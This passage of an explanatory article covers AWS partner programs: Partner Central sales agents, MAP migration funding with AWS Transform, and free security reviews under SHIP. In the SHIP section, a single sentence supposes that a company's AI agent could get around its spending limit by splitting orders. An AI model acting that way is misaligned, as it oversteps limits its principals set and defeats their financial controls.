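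Yanchyshyn also cited 15% higher win rates and deals that close 44% faster. Those figures are for a different agent, which helps AWS staff match customers with partners, so they are weak evidence about the tools partners use.

The agents also decide which registered deals go to AWS's salespeople. According to Thayer and Kandaswamy's *Sell smarter with AWS*, the decision depends partly on an Opportunity Quality Score, which the salespeople can see. The agents suggest improvements to each submission to make AWS staff more likely to get involved.

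A partner can raise its score by describing the customer's problem and desired result, naming the AWS services involved and keeping the record current. These criteria are sensible, but an AI model can write a specific, complete description of a weak deal. If most partners let agents write their submissions, the score may predict less accurately which customers will buy.

Danny Banks of the security company WatchGuard told Thayer and Kandaswamy that the system provides the right amount of AWS involvement without taking accounts away from WatchGuard's resellers. He added that working more closely with AWS's salespeople "remains our ultimate objective". A small partner whose deals rarely score well could end up interacting mostly with software.

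Partners must also move to the newer version of Partner Central before they can use the agents. *Announcing AWS Partner Central in the AWS Management Console* (Kandaswamy, Schreiber and Voytko) tells partners to involve their IT department, because the move requires linking accounts and planning who gets access. It lists eleven firms that offer help with the move.

### The Migration Acceleration Program on AWS Transform

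AWS's Migration Acceleration Program (MAP) helps pay to move companies' systems to the AWS cloud. AWS extended the program's simpler approval process to migrations worth up to $10 million a year to AWS, according to *Announcing streamlined Migration Acceleration Program (MAP) funding and approval process* (2024). In March 2026, AWS also began funding new AI systems through MAP, ChannelE2E reports.

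A MAP project has three phases: Assess, Mobilize, and Migrate and Modernize. AWS Transform is a separate service, launched in 2025, whose agents do much of the technical work in a migration. At re:Invent, AWS combined MAP and AWS Transform in a single workflow that, according to Haranas, runs "from first opportunity discovery to final cash/credit disbursement".

Suppose the bus company's door-seal supplier wants to move 80 servers out of its factory. The table shows how agents in Transform and Partner Central could help.

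| Stage | What agents can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the project | Check whether it qualifies for MAP; draft the funding request | Persuade the company to move |
| Assess | List the 80 servers, find out which ones depend on each other and estimate the cost on AWS | Decide which systems are worth moving |
| Mobilize | Group the servers into batches and plan the network | Agree on security rules, train staff and approve a trial |
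| Migrate and Modernize | Help move the servers and rewrite old code | Choose a weekend when the factory can stop taking orders; check that everything works |
| Payment | Take the claim through to payout | Confirm the figures and resolve disputes |

The agents save the most time on reading and converting. A person might need weeks to trace the connections between 80 servers, some of which nobody has documented. But the factory's managers still have to agree on a weekend for the migration, and that may take them just as long as before.

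The partner's gain depends on how it charges. Suppose a migration takes 1,000 hours at a cost to the partner of $100 an hour, and the customer pays $130,000, leaving a profit of $30,000. If agents save 300 hours and the price is fixed, the profit doubles to $60,000. If the partner instead bills $130 an hour, its revenue falls to $91,000 and its profit to $21,000. AWS's tool therefore gives partners another reason to move to fixed prices, which AWS's own engineers already offer.

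AWS also encourages speed by rating partners on how quickly they deliver migrations. In September, it corrected the measurement period in its guide from 180 days to 90.

Partners used to receive Migration Acceleration Program (MAP) funding when they finished a project or reached a milestone, but AWS later tied claims to its revenue from the migrated systems. A partner can therefore finish a migration and still wait for payment until the customer's usage appears in AWS's figures. When MAP switches to the new revenue tags in 2027, a missing tag could delay or reduce the payment.

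Credits lower an AWS bill, but a partner can't pay its engineers with them. AWS's current funding page lists money for migration assessments and for moving systems into production, but doesn't include amounts. AWS promises to calculate funding the same way for the same activity in every program and region, which should make the next project easier to price than the first.

### The Security Health Improvement Program

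Any AWS customer, at any support level, can get a free review through the Security Health Improvement Program (SHIP). AWS says the review takes about two hours. It starts with a 45-minute meeting about the customer's priorities, followed by a 60-minute meeting about the findings and what to improve. The customer then gets a prioritized list of improvements.

The program covers ten core areas of security, according to AWS's *ICYMI* (2026), a digest of its security blog. A review this short relies on data about the customer's AWS systems. It could reveal, for example, that the bus company has an old administrator account with no second login step, but it is much less likely to reveal that the company's agent can get around its spending limit by splitting orders.

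Partners help deliver the reviews around the world, but AWS has not published what a partner must do to join or what AWS pays it for a review. In April, well before re:Invent, Platformr (2026), which sells software for running cloud systems, announced that AWS had chosen it as a launch partner. Its software can fix the problems a review finds, and Platformr advertises a first-year license that AWS funds.

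If a partner isn't paid for the review, it has to earn its money from the work that follows. Suppose each review takes eight hours, including preparation, and costs the partner $800, while a typical repair project brings a profit of $3,000. The partner breaks even only if more than one customer in four hires it. A firm that already manages the customer's systems should break even more easily than one new to the customer, since it knows the account and needs less time to prepare.

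A partner that makes its money from repairs also has a reason to make the problems sound serious. AWS has a sales interest too, since it says the review helps its account team "prioritize the right services and programs". The bus company can protect itself by asking to see the data behind each finding and getting a second quote for any large repair.
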